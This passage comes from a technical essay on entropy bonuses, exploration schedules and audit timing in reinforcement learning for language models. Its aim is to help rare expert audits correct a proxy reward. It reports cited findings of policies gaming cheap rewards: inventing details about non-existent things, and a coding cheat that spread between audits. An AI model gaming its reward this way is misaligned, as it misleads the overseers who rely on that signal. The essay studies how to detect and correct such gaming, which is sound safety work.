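When the steps are large, the bonus can lead to audits without making the policy respond to them well. This happens in the example with a third action, M, which has the same proxy reward as G but is worth only 0.5 to the expert. Without a bonus, about 91% of runs ended on H.

With τ = 0.2, G and M each keep a probability of about 0.67%, so an expert audits one of them early in almost every million-rollout run. The first such audit determines which action the run ends on. It is equally likely to fall on either, so about half of the runs end on G, worth 2, and half on M, worth 0.5. The average result improves from about 1 to 1.25, but about half of the runs now end on the worst action.

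The bonus can't undo this commitment because its own gradient contains the factor π(a). After an audit of M, G has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and the bonus would need more than 10²¹ rollouts to narrow the gap between their logits by one unit. A theorem in the 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues has the same weakness in general form. It guarantees only that each step with exact gradients multiplies the distance to the optimal logits by at most 1 − τη × (the smallest action probability).

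A *log barrier* penalizes small probabilities more strongly by adding the average of log π over all actions, multiplied by a weight, to the objective. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that, with exact gradients, a log barrier with a suitable weight replaces the exponential training times of the plain softmax gradient with a bound that grows only with the square of the numbers of states and actions. In case B, a log barrier with a weight of 0.1 would hold G at 4.8%, about a thousand times its level under an entropy bonus with the same weight. Its pull towards a rare action also doesn't vanish as the action's probability approaches zero, so it would close a logit gap of 50 between M and the other two actions in about 5,000 rollouts. But in a large output space, a log barrier has to spread the probability over all outputs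 too.

### Why large output spaces are harder

A language model chooses from about a hundred thousand tokens at each position. Suppose that one action earns 1 and 100,000 others earn 0. The optimal policy under a bonus gives each of the others a probability e^(−1/τ) times that of the best action, so their total probability is

100,000 e^(−1/τ) / (1 + 100,000 e^(−1/τ))

With τ = 0.1, the 100,000 alternatives together receive 82% of the probability, whereas the same weight left only 0.0045% on the worse action when there were two. Keeping the total below 1% requires τ below about 0.062, which gives each alternative a probability of at most about one in ten million. If an expert would rate one of them highly, an audit rate of p = 0.001 means that it is audited on average once in at least about ten billion rollouts. A log barrier would do no better, since any method that divides 1% equally among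 100,000 alternatives gives each the same share.

Shen proves a more general bound for complete responses. It limits the loss that the bonus can cause to

τ × log(number of possible responses / number of optimal responses)

plus a term that shrinks as training approaches the optimum of the combined objective. The loss can therefore be larger when responses are longer and good ones are rarer. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, a plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but it brought no gain when only a few were.

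For long responses, the entropy bonus needs a very small weight. Suppose that a response has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and that ten tokens would be equally good at every position. The 10^1,000 right responses are then only about one in e^9,210 of all possible responses. A bonus with weight τ makes each right response e^(1/τ) times as likely as each wrong one, so right responses get most of the probability only if 1/τ is above about 9,210, or τ is below about 0.00011. With a weight of 0.001, completely random text would receive a bonus of 11.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

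These figures describe the optimum, which a training run may take a very long time to approach. A pretrained model gives nonsensical tokens almost no probability, and because of the factor π(a), the bonus raises that probability only slowly at first. A run may therefore look stable for some time before its entropy rises sharply, and a bonus weight well above the theoretical limit may do no harm within the training budget.

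### The same weight in different runs

Choosing the weight of an entropy bonus is difficult, as early experiments with Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, show. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares weights of 0.001 and 0.005. The larger weight was better at preventing entropy collapse and gave higher test scores.

They later tried five constant weights on a different starting model, a checkpoint of their own 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With a weight of 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. With 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner for larger weights. The weight of 0.005, the better choice in the earlier experiment, was now far too large. The training data also mattered. In two runs that both used a weight of 0.001 and differed only in their mathematics problems,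 entropy fell steadily in one and rose steadily in the other.

The *adaptive entropy control* method of He and colleagues therefore adjusts the bonus's weight according to the measured entropy. The weight starts at zero. At each training step, it rises by 0.005 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 nats per token and falls by 0.005 if entropy is above it. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. This kept the mathematics model's entropy generally above 0.2 throughout training, while its score on a competition test rose steadily.

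In a separate run with four updates per batch of rollouts, adaptive control prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable. He et al. suspect that the bonus raised the probability of many unsuitable tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. They advise against the method when each batch is used for many updates. With only one update per batch, entropy declined gradually without any bonus, and final scores were higher than with two or four. If a policy becomes certain too quickly, using each rollout only once may be a safer first step than adding a bonus.

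He et al. also leave out groups in which all rollouts earn the same reward, because these groups can make training unstable. Only the entropy bonus acts on such groups, and they include those for prompts where the policy has settled on a single rewarded answer. Leaving them out therefore removes the bonus where variety has already disappeared, which would matter for a policy with rare audits.

### Plain and selective bonuses

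Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, examined a run whose entropy exploded. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus weight of 0.005, and entropy rose sharply at step 40. The model then gave nearly equal probability to all tokens in its vocabulary at the first position of its answer to a competition problem, and went on to produce meaningless text. Before training, most tokens in its answers had low entropy, and the few with high entropy were mainly words that set the direction of the argument, such as "Then". After the explosion, entropy was high almost everywhere. One odd token probably makes the next one harder to predict, so the disorder grows along the response. With a weight of 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus had almost no effect on it.

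In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also report that entropy collapsed under ordinary GRPO and exploded when they added a term to maximise it.

Two methods from September 2025 limit the bonus to tokens that might be useful:

- **AEnt**, by Shen, calculates entropy only over the model's more likely tokens, leaving out the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. It also adjusts the weight to keep this restricted entropy within a chosen range.
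- **SIREN**, by Jiang and colleagues, uses only the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given probability, and only at the positions with the highest entropy. It also replaces the bonus with a penalty for moving away from the entropy measured at the start of training.

The table compares them with a plain bonus. The figures are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for AEnt and five for SIREN.

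| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answers | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, same model, majority votes | 48.7% | 49.2% | 54.6% |

A plain entropy bonus added less than one percentage point in every row, but it did save some time, as the theory would suggest. In the first experiment, ordinary GRPO took 57 GPU hours to reach its best score. The model with a plain bonus matched that score in 49 hours and AEnt matched it in 35, though AEnt took 69 hours to reach its own best score.

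The selective methods improved the scores more, but each combines several changes. When Jiang and colleagues removed SIREN's anchor to the initial entropy and kept the two restrictions on tokens, entropy rose far too high even with a weight of 0.0001, and the average score for single answers fell to 30.6%. When they kept only the anchor, the majority-vote score was 52.3%, most of the way to the full method's 54.6%. Controlling the level of entropy therefore seems at least as important as choosing the right tokens. Shen found less benefit from controlling entropy. In one comparison, a constant weight with the restricted entropy scored about as well as an adaptive weight, although entropy and response length grew sharply.

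SIREN's gain was three times as large for majority votes as for single answers. On most benchmarks, its lead in the share of problems solved at least once also grew with more attempts. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus also helped mainly with repeated attempts, so average accuracy may understate how useful a bonus would be for a policy that is rarely audited. However, all these experiments used reliable automatic checks, so they don't show whether the extra variety would include behaviour that a misleading signal doesn't reward.

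### Randomness without direction

An entropy bonus depends only on the policy's current probabilities, so it contains no information about which unlikely outputs should become more likely. In the 2020 paper, Mei and colleagues describe the exploration it encourages as "not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that more data could remove. If two actions have the same average reward, the bonus favours the same probability for both, even if experts have audited one a thousand times and the other never. A method designed to make good use of audits would choose the unaudited action more often.

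An entropy bonus makes every behaviour that the proxy signal ranks low more common, including the many that it ranks low correctly.

A bonus also rewards variety among outputs, which may not be variety among behaviours. Suppose that H in case B stands for an approach that the policy can word in 1,000 ways, while G has only one wording. Each wording of H earns the same cheap reward, so under a bonus the probability of G is

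1 / (1 + 1,000 e^(1/τ))

With τ = 0.2, G's probability falls from 0.67% to 0.00067%, and the expected number of audits of G per million rollouts falls from 7 to 0.007. The policy has more entropy than before, but almost all of the increase is in the wording of H. If G were the approach with many wordings, the bonus would favour G instead, and the number of wordings would be just as irrelevant.

*Semantic entropy* is meant to measure the more useful kind of variety. Cao and colleagues compute it by sampling several responses to a problem, grouping those with the same final answer, and taking the entropy over the groups. They use it to order training problems from easy to hard, not as a bonus. A bonus on semantic entropy would not reward mere changes in wording, but it would help with audits only if the groups matched the distinctions the expert makes. Grouping by final answer would put an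 elegant proof and a clumsy one in the same group if they reached the same conclusion. It would also not have helped Ding's network, whose answers were balanced but no better than chance.

The best reply to these objections is that the bonus only has to keep the alternatives common enough for the expert to see them, and the expert can then identify the good ones. Case B supports this reply, since a bonus weight of 0.2 turned a likely failure into a likely success without using any information about G.

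The reply can also apply to a language model. A behaviour that appears once in a million rollouts may contain no strange tokens and simply require six choices in a row that the model makes 10% of the time each. If a bonus at those positions raised each probability to 20%, the behaviour would appear about once in 16,000 rollouts, and the average wait for it to be audited at p = 0.001 would fall from a billion rollouts to about 16 million. This is an argument for methods like SIREN, which raise entropy at positions where the model is already uncertain and avoid spreading probability across the whole vocabulary.

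However, the same change would make many other unusual combinations more common, and the audits have to cover those too. If the policy uses 12% of a million rollouts for behaviours that the cheap signal does not reward, those rollouts receive about 120 audits. An expert has a 95% chance of seeing a given behaviour at least once if its expected number of audits is three, so 120 audits are enough for about 40 equally common behaviours. If the policy can use only 1% of its rollouts this way, they receive about 10 audits, which are enough for about three behaviours.

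## Exploration schedules and the timing of audits

An entropy bonus with a constant weight is a compromise, because a policy needs more randomness while it is learning than afterwards. In case B of the two-action example, a weight that made the policy choose the better action often enough for an expert to see it also made the policy still sometimes choose the worse one after learning which was better. An *exploration schedule* changes the amount of randomness during training, usually by reducing it.

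Constant randomness in an agent's actions can change which behaviour is best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give an example with three states. If the agent never acts at random, a risky action has a value of 75.8 and a safer one 74.9. If half of its actions are random, the risky action often leads to a serious mistake one step later, and the safer one becomes slightly better, at 58.8 compared with 58.6. An agent that learns under this much randomness can therefore learn to prefer the safer action, which is the wrong choice once the randomness ends.

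### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Under the classical condition for a good exploration schedule, the agent must try every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Singh and colleagues call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. They prove that SARSA(0), a simple algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, converges to the best policy under a GLIE schedule and some standard conditions on rewards and learning rates.

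One of their examples is a rule that picks a random action with probability

ε = c/n

and otherwise the action that currently looks best. Here n is the number of visits to the state so far, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each random choice becomes less likely than the last, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent never stops exploring for good.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the true reward on every visit. When audits are rare, most visits give only the proxy reward, so exploration can take very long to reveal the true one. Suppose there is one state with two actions, c is 0.9, and the proxy reward favours the worse action. The agent then tries the better action with probability 0.45/n, or about 6.5 times in a million rollouts. If experts audit each rollout with probability p = 0.001, the expected number of audits of the better action is 0.0065.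 Raising that number to 1 would take about 10⁹⁶⁵ rollouts. The schedule still meets the GLIE condition, because auditing a small fraction of infinitely many tries still gives infinitely many audits.

Singh and colleagues also note that when exploration fades, the agent's actions can become optimal, but it adapts to new information more and more slowly. With persistent exploration, it can always adapt, but it never stops making some bad choices. Slow adaptation is especially harmful when an expert's verdict may contradict the proxy signal late in training.

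### Steering entropy along a curve

A language model has no table of values, so developers usually schedule its entropy instead. *Entrocraft*, a method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, does this by choosing which rollouts to learn from. (This is a different group from the one behind *Audit Where Hacks Pay*.) Each training step works as follows:

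1. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm computes their advantages as usual.
2. The algorithm compares the policy's current entropy with a target range.
3. If entropy is too low, it discards every answer with a positive advantage. If entropy is too high, it discards every answer with a negative one. Within the range, it keeps them all.
4. The policy trains on the remaining answers.

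Reinforcing likely answers lowers entropy and discouraging them raises it, so the filter can move entropy into the target range within a few steps. The developer can then lower the range over time, much as one would lower a learning rate.

The Entrocraft paper compares three entropy schedules for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems. One held entropy at 0.5, while the other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. With the constant target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples and accuracy fell. With both falling schedules, the model kept improving up to 400,000 samples, and the linear schedule did slightly better.

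The paper's explanation is that wrong answers become scarce as the model improves. Steps that raise entropy use only answers with negative advantages, so late in training they rely on very few samples. A falling entropy target needs fewer of these steps.

The next table compares the linear schedule with ordinary GRPO and two other methods of preserving entropy. *Clip-Higher* raises the upper clipping limit, and *Clip-Cov* stops updates on a few high-covariance tokens. AIME 2025 is a much harder test than MATH-500.

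| Method | MATH-500 after 100,000 samples | After 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 samples | After 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2% | 76.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 76.0% | 78.8% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5% | 77.5% | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| Entrocraft | 76.9% | 79.9% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

GRPO gained almost nothing from the last 300,000 samples. After 300,000 samples, Clip-Cov scored slightly higher than Entrocraft on MATH-500 (79.7% compared with 79.3%), but then its entropy exploded and its score dropped. A method that looks best for most of a run can therefore be a poor choice for a longer one.

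Entropy doesn't have to fall steadily. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three other entropy curves by changing the clipping limits during training. The table shows average scores across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 46.5% |
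| Entropy rises, then falls | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Entropy falls, rises, then falls | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| Entropy oscillates within a narrowing range | 55.1% | 48.4% |

Chen and colleagues recommend the first shape for models that have already had supervised finetuning and the second for base models. The scores support the second recommendation only weakly, because oscillation had the higher average on Qwen2.5-7B. All three shapes beat the entropy bonus on both models, though only slightly on Qwen2.5-7B. On the mathematics model, the scheduled runs earned less reward than the others early in training and more later, so a developer who compared them early would have preferred the wrong ones.

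All these experiments used reliable rewards, and Entrocraft's filter would interfere with rare audits. In case B, an expert's verdict on the better action G gives that rollout a very large positive advantage. If entropy is below the target, the filter discards the rollout, along with the only verdict that could have corrected the policy. A developer could exempt audited rollouts from the filter, but the average update would still differ from the one an expert would give, because the filter removes advantages of one sign from all the other rollouts. The filter also can't restore an answer that the policy no longer produces.

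### Keeping entropy near its starting level

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) change the updates instead of discarding rollouts. One of their methods, REPO, lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. At each iteration, it doubles the strength of this adjustment if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if entropy is above. Another method, ADAPO, controls entropy by adjusting the upper clipping limit.

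In one set of experiments, entropy over the whole run predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end. Runs with similar entropy for most of training scored about the same even if they differed in the last few steps. This supports schedules that keep entropy high early and let it fall late, although a correlation across training methods can't show that entropy caused the differences in accuracy.

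A second experiment more closely resembles correcting a policy late in training. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps, then continued training on the other task. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models trained with REPO could still explore and did better. The experiment did not involve audits, but an expert verdict that contradicts the signal used between audits also requires the policy to learn something new after it has converged.

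Implementation errors can affect entropy as much as a schedule does. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding the model's log-probabilities to 16 bits made clipping hold back unlikely tokens more than intended. After they fixed this and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose in a set-up where it had collapsed. They got their best result on AppWorld by combining these numerical fixes with fresh rollouts for every update, without an explicit method for controlling entropy.

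### Rolling back after a collapse

A developer could also wait to adjust entropy until a problem appears. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. They argue against a permanent entropy bonus because the policy explores enough early in training, and a bonus at that stage may stop it from exploiting strategies it has just found to work.

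Their method raises an alarm if entropy has fallen sharply while the reward has stayed flat:

H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

H and a are moving averages of entropy and answer score, u is the current update, w is the length of the window, and the two δs are thresholds. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the method restores the policy and the optimizer from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Training then resumes with an entropy bonus weight of 0.005 and a learning rate lowered from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

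In the main run, Tang and colleagues resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher on validation questions than in the original continuation. But this is weak evidence for the stronger bonus, because they also changed the learning rate and do not describe a run that resumed from the checkpoint with both settings unchanged. The score of 42.3% at step 25 came from an evaluation that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. The agent scored 35.7% with 50 rounds, so the larger allowance may explain part of the apparent improvement.

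The alarm also depends on tracking the right reward. Tang and colleagues used a language model to compare each answer with a known correct one, which gives better information than most cheap signals. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the cheap reward kept rising while the expert's reward levelled off, and between 41% and 66% of the cheap reward's gain was unsupported by the expert's reward. Some of the policies had learned to answer at least 97% of test questions by inventing details about things that don't exist. An alarm that waits for a flat reward would treat falling entropy and a rising cheap reward as healthy learning.

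The same thing happens in case B. During the first thousand rollouts, entropy falls from 0.69 to about 0.03 nats while the average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.995. By the time the reward levels off, almost no entropy remains, so only an alarm with a well-chosen window would detect the collapse.

Watching the expert's scores would fix this in principle, but there are too few of them. The *Long-MDR* run collected 512 rollouts per step, or 12,800 over 25 steps. With p = 0.001, an expert would have audited about 13 of them. If experts approve half of the outputs, it takes about 100 audits to measure the approval rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A roll-back also undoes everything the policy learned from earlier audits, so a developer would want to keep those verdicts and reuse them.

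### Letting entropy fall with the audits

In most of these schedules, the target depends on the number of training steps or on the policy's entropy, neither of which measures how much the expert has checked. The alternative proposed here is to let entropy fall as the number of audits received increases. The calculations were again done by hand, and no published experiment has tested the rule.

Singh and colleagues' schedule is a precedent for counting something other than steps, because it counts visits to a state. In the example with c = 0.9, suppose that n starts at 1 and increases only when an audit arrives. If the agent keeps favouring the worse action over a million rollouts with about 1,000 audits, the expected number of audits of the better action rises from 0.0065 to about 3.4, and the chance of at least one rises from under 1% to about 97%. The agent has to try the better action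 about 3,400 times instead of 6.5, which is still only 0.3% of its rollouts. If that action had turned out to be worse, the extra exploration would have reduced the total reward only slightly.

For a policy without such a table, the rule could require a minimum number of audits before a behaviour may become rare. If training holds a behaviour at probability m, collecting k audits of it takes on average

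k/(p × m)

rollouts. Ten audits with p = 0.01 and m = 0.01 take 100,000 rollouts, and with p = 0.001 they take a million. The actual number varies a good deal. In the first case, the tenth audit arrives somewhere between 48,000 and 171,000 rollouts in 95% of runs. A schedule based on steps would lower entropy at the same time in all of these runs, whereas one based on audits would wait.

Ten audits are enough to notice that an expert values one behaviour at 2 and another at 1, but not to detect small differences. If an expert approves 60% of outputs of one kind and 50% of another, measuring the difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 audits of each kind. If each kind makes up 1% of outputs and each rollout is audited with probability p = 0.01, collecting those audits takes around two million rollouts.

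The rule also has to count audits separately for each behaviour. In a typical case B run, all the audits fall on H, so a rule that lowered the entropy target as the total number of audits rose would let G disappear without being audited. To keep separate counts, someone must first sort the outputs into behaviours that matter to the expert. A developer can do this for two known ways of solving a problem, but not for a solution that nobody has thought of.

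### Moving the audits to the beginning

A developer could carry out the audits while G is still common, instead of keeping G common until the audits arrive. In case B, 1,000 audits spread evenly over a million rollouts have a 94% chance of missing G. If the expert carries out all of them during the first 10,000 rollouts, p is 0.1 instead of 0.001 in that period. The policy produces G about 43 times in those rollouts if no audit intervenes, so the expected number of audits of G is 4.3, and the chance of missing it is e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%.

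The corrections also become smaller, because they are now divided by 0.1. An audited G earns 20 instead of 2,000. In the version with a third, mediocre action M, an audit of M on the first rollout used to raise its logit by 33 and commit the policy to it. With p = 0.1, it raises the logit by only 0.33, so a single audit no longer decides the outcome. This agrees with the result in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that frequent mild audits beat rare severe ones, although the paper varied the total number of audits, not their timing.

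Using the whole audit budget in the first 10,000 rollouts has a serious drawback, because the policy then trains only on the unaudited reward, which still favours H. The audits typically raise the probability of G to about 99.95%, but the unaudited reward then reverses this at about the same speed, so H returns to even odds after roughly another 10,000 rollouts. For most of the remaining 980,000, the policy almost always chooses H, as it would have if the expert had never seen G.

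Saving some audits for later can prevent this. While the policy prefers G, most later audits check G and reward it, and one such audit within those 10,000 rollouts usually makes a return to H unlikely. The table gives approximate results for four ways of dividing the 1,000 audits. Each correction uses the audit probability at the time.

| Audits in the first 10,000 rollouts | Audits in the remaining 990,000 | Chance of missing G at first | Chance of no audit in the next 10,000 |
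|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 2.1% | 36% |
| 700 | 300 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 12% | 0.6% |

With 300 audits held back, about one run in ten fails, compared with more than nine in ten if the audits are evenly spread. The best way to divide the audits depends on how quickly the policy learns and how strongly the proxy signal favours the wrong action, so these figures don't show how to divide them in real training.

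Auditing earlier helps much less with false positives. In case A, the policy makes the mistake most of the time, so audits find it whenever they happen. The mistake also returns if the audits stop.

Some errors also appear only during training. In the LeetCode experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, for example, the cheat became common during 80 steps of training without audits. An expert who had used up the audit budget before then would have had little to correct and no audits left for later. Auditing more whenever audits reveal errors would help with such cheats, but not in case B, where audits of H never show a disagreement.

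A developer could instead use the early verdicts to correct the automated reward signal, for example by adding a test that detects G or by retraining a reward model. The policy would then keep receiving the corrected reward after the audits ended. This works only to the extent that the correction generalises to outputs the expert has not seen, and finding new errors would still require new audits.

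### Auditing before training, or learning more slowly

The expert could also audit the starting policy before any training. In case B, that policy chooses G half the time, so ten audited outputs would include G with a probability of 99.9%. The policy doesn't change during the audit, and if the expert examines every sampled output, the verdicts don't have to be divided by a small probability. They could go into the cheap signal or into a short phase of supervised finetuning. But the audits would cover only what the policy already does. A behaviour that appears once in a million outputs would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first thousand, and a cheat that the policy learns later might not appear at all.

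A lower learning rate gives the expert more time without moving any audits. In case B, the expected number of audits of G before the logit gap reaches x is

(p/2η) × (x + 1 − e^(−x))

where η is the learning rate. Only the ratio p/η matters, so dividing the learning rate by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the audit probability by 100. With η = 0.001 and the 1,000 audits spread evenly over the million rollouts, the chance of missing G is again about 1.4%. The product of learning rate and correction is also the same as with early audits, and because the audits never stop, the cheap signal doesn't get a chance to take over.

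A lower learning rate requires more computation, since after a million rollouts the policy has learned only about as much as it would have in 10,000 at the original rate. It therefore suits a developer who can easily generate more rollouts but can't get the expert's verdicts any sooner. If rollouts take a lot of computation, as they did for the *Long-MDR* agent, it is more practical to audit early and hold some audits in reserve. Raising the learning rate again later would save computation, but with p = 0.001, a hundredfold increase would also make the step from every later correction a hundred times as large.
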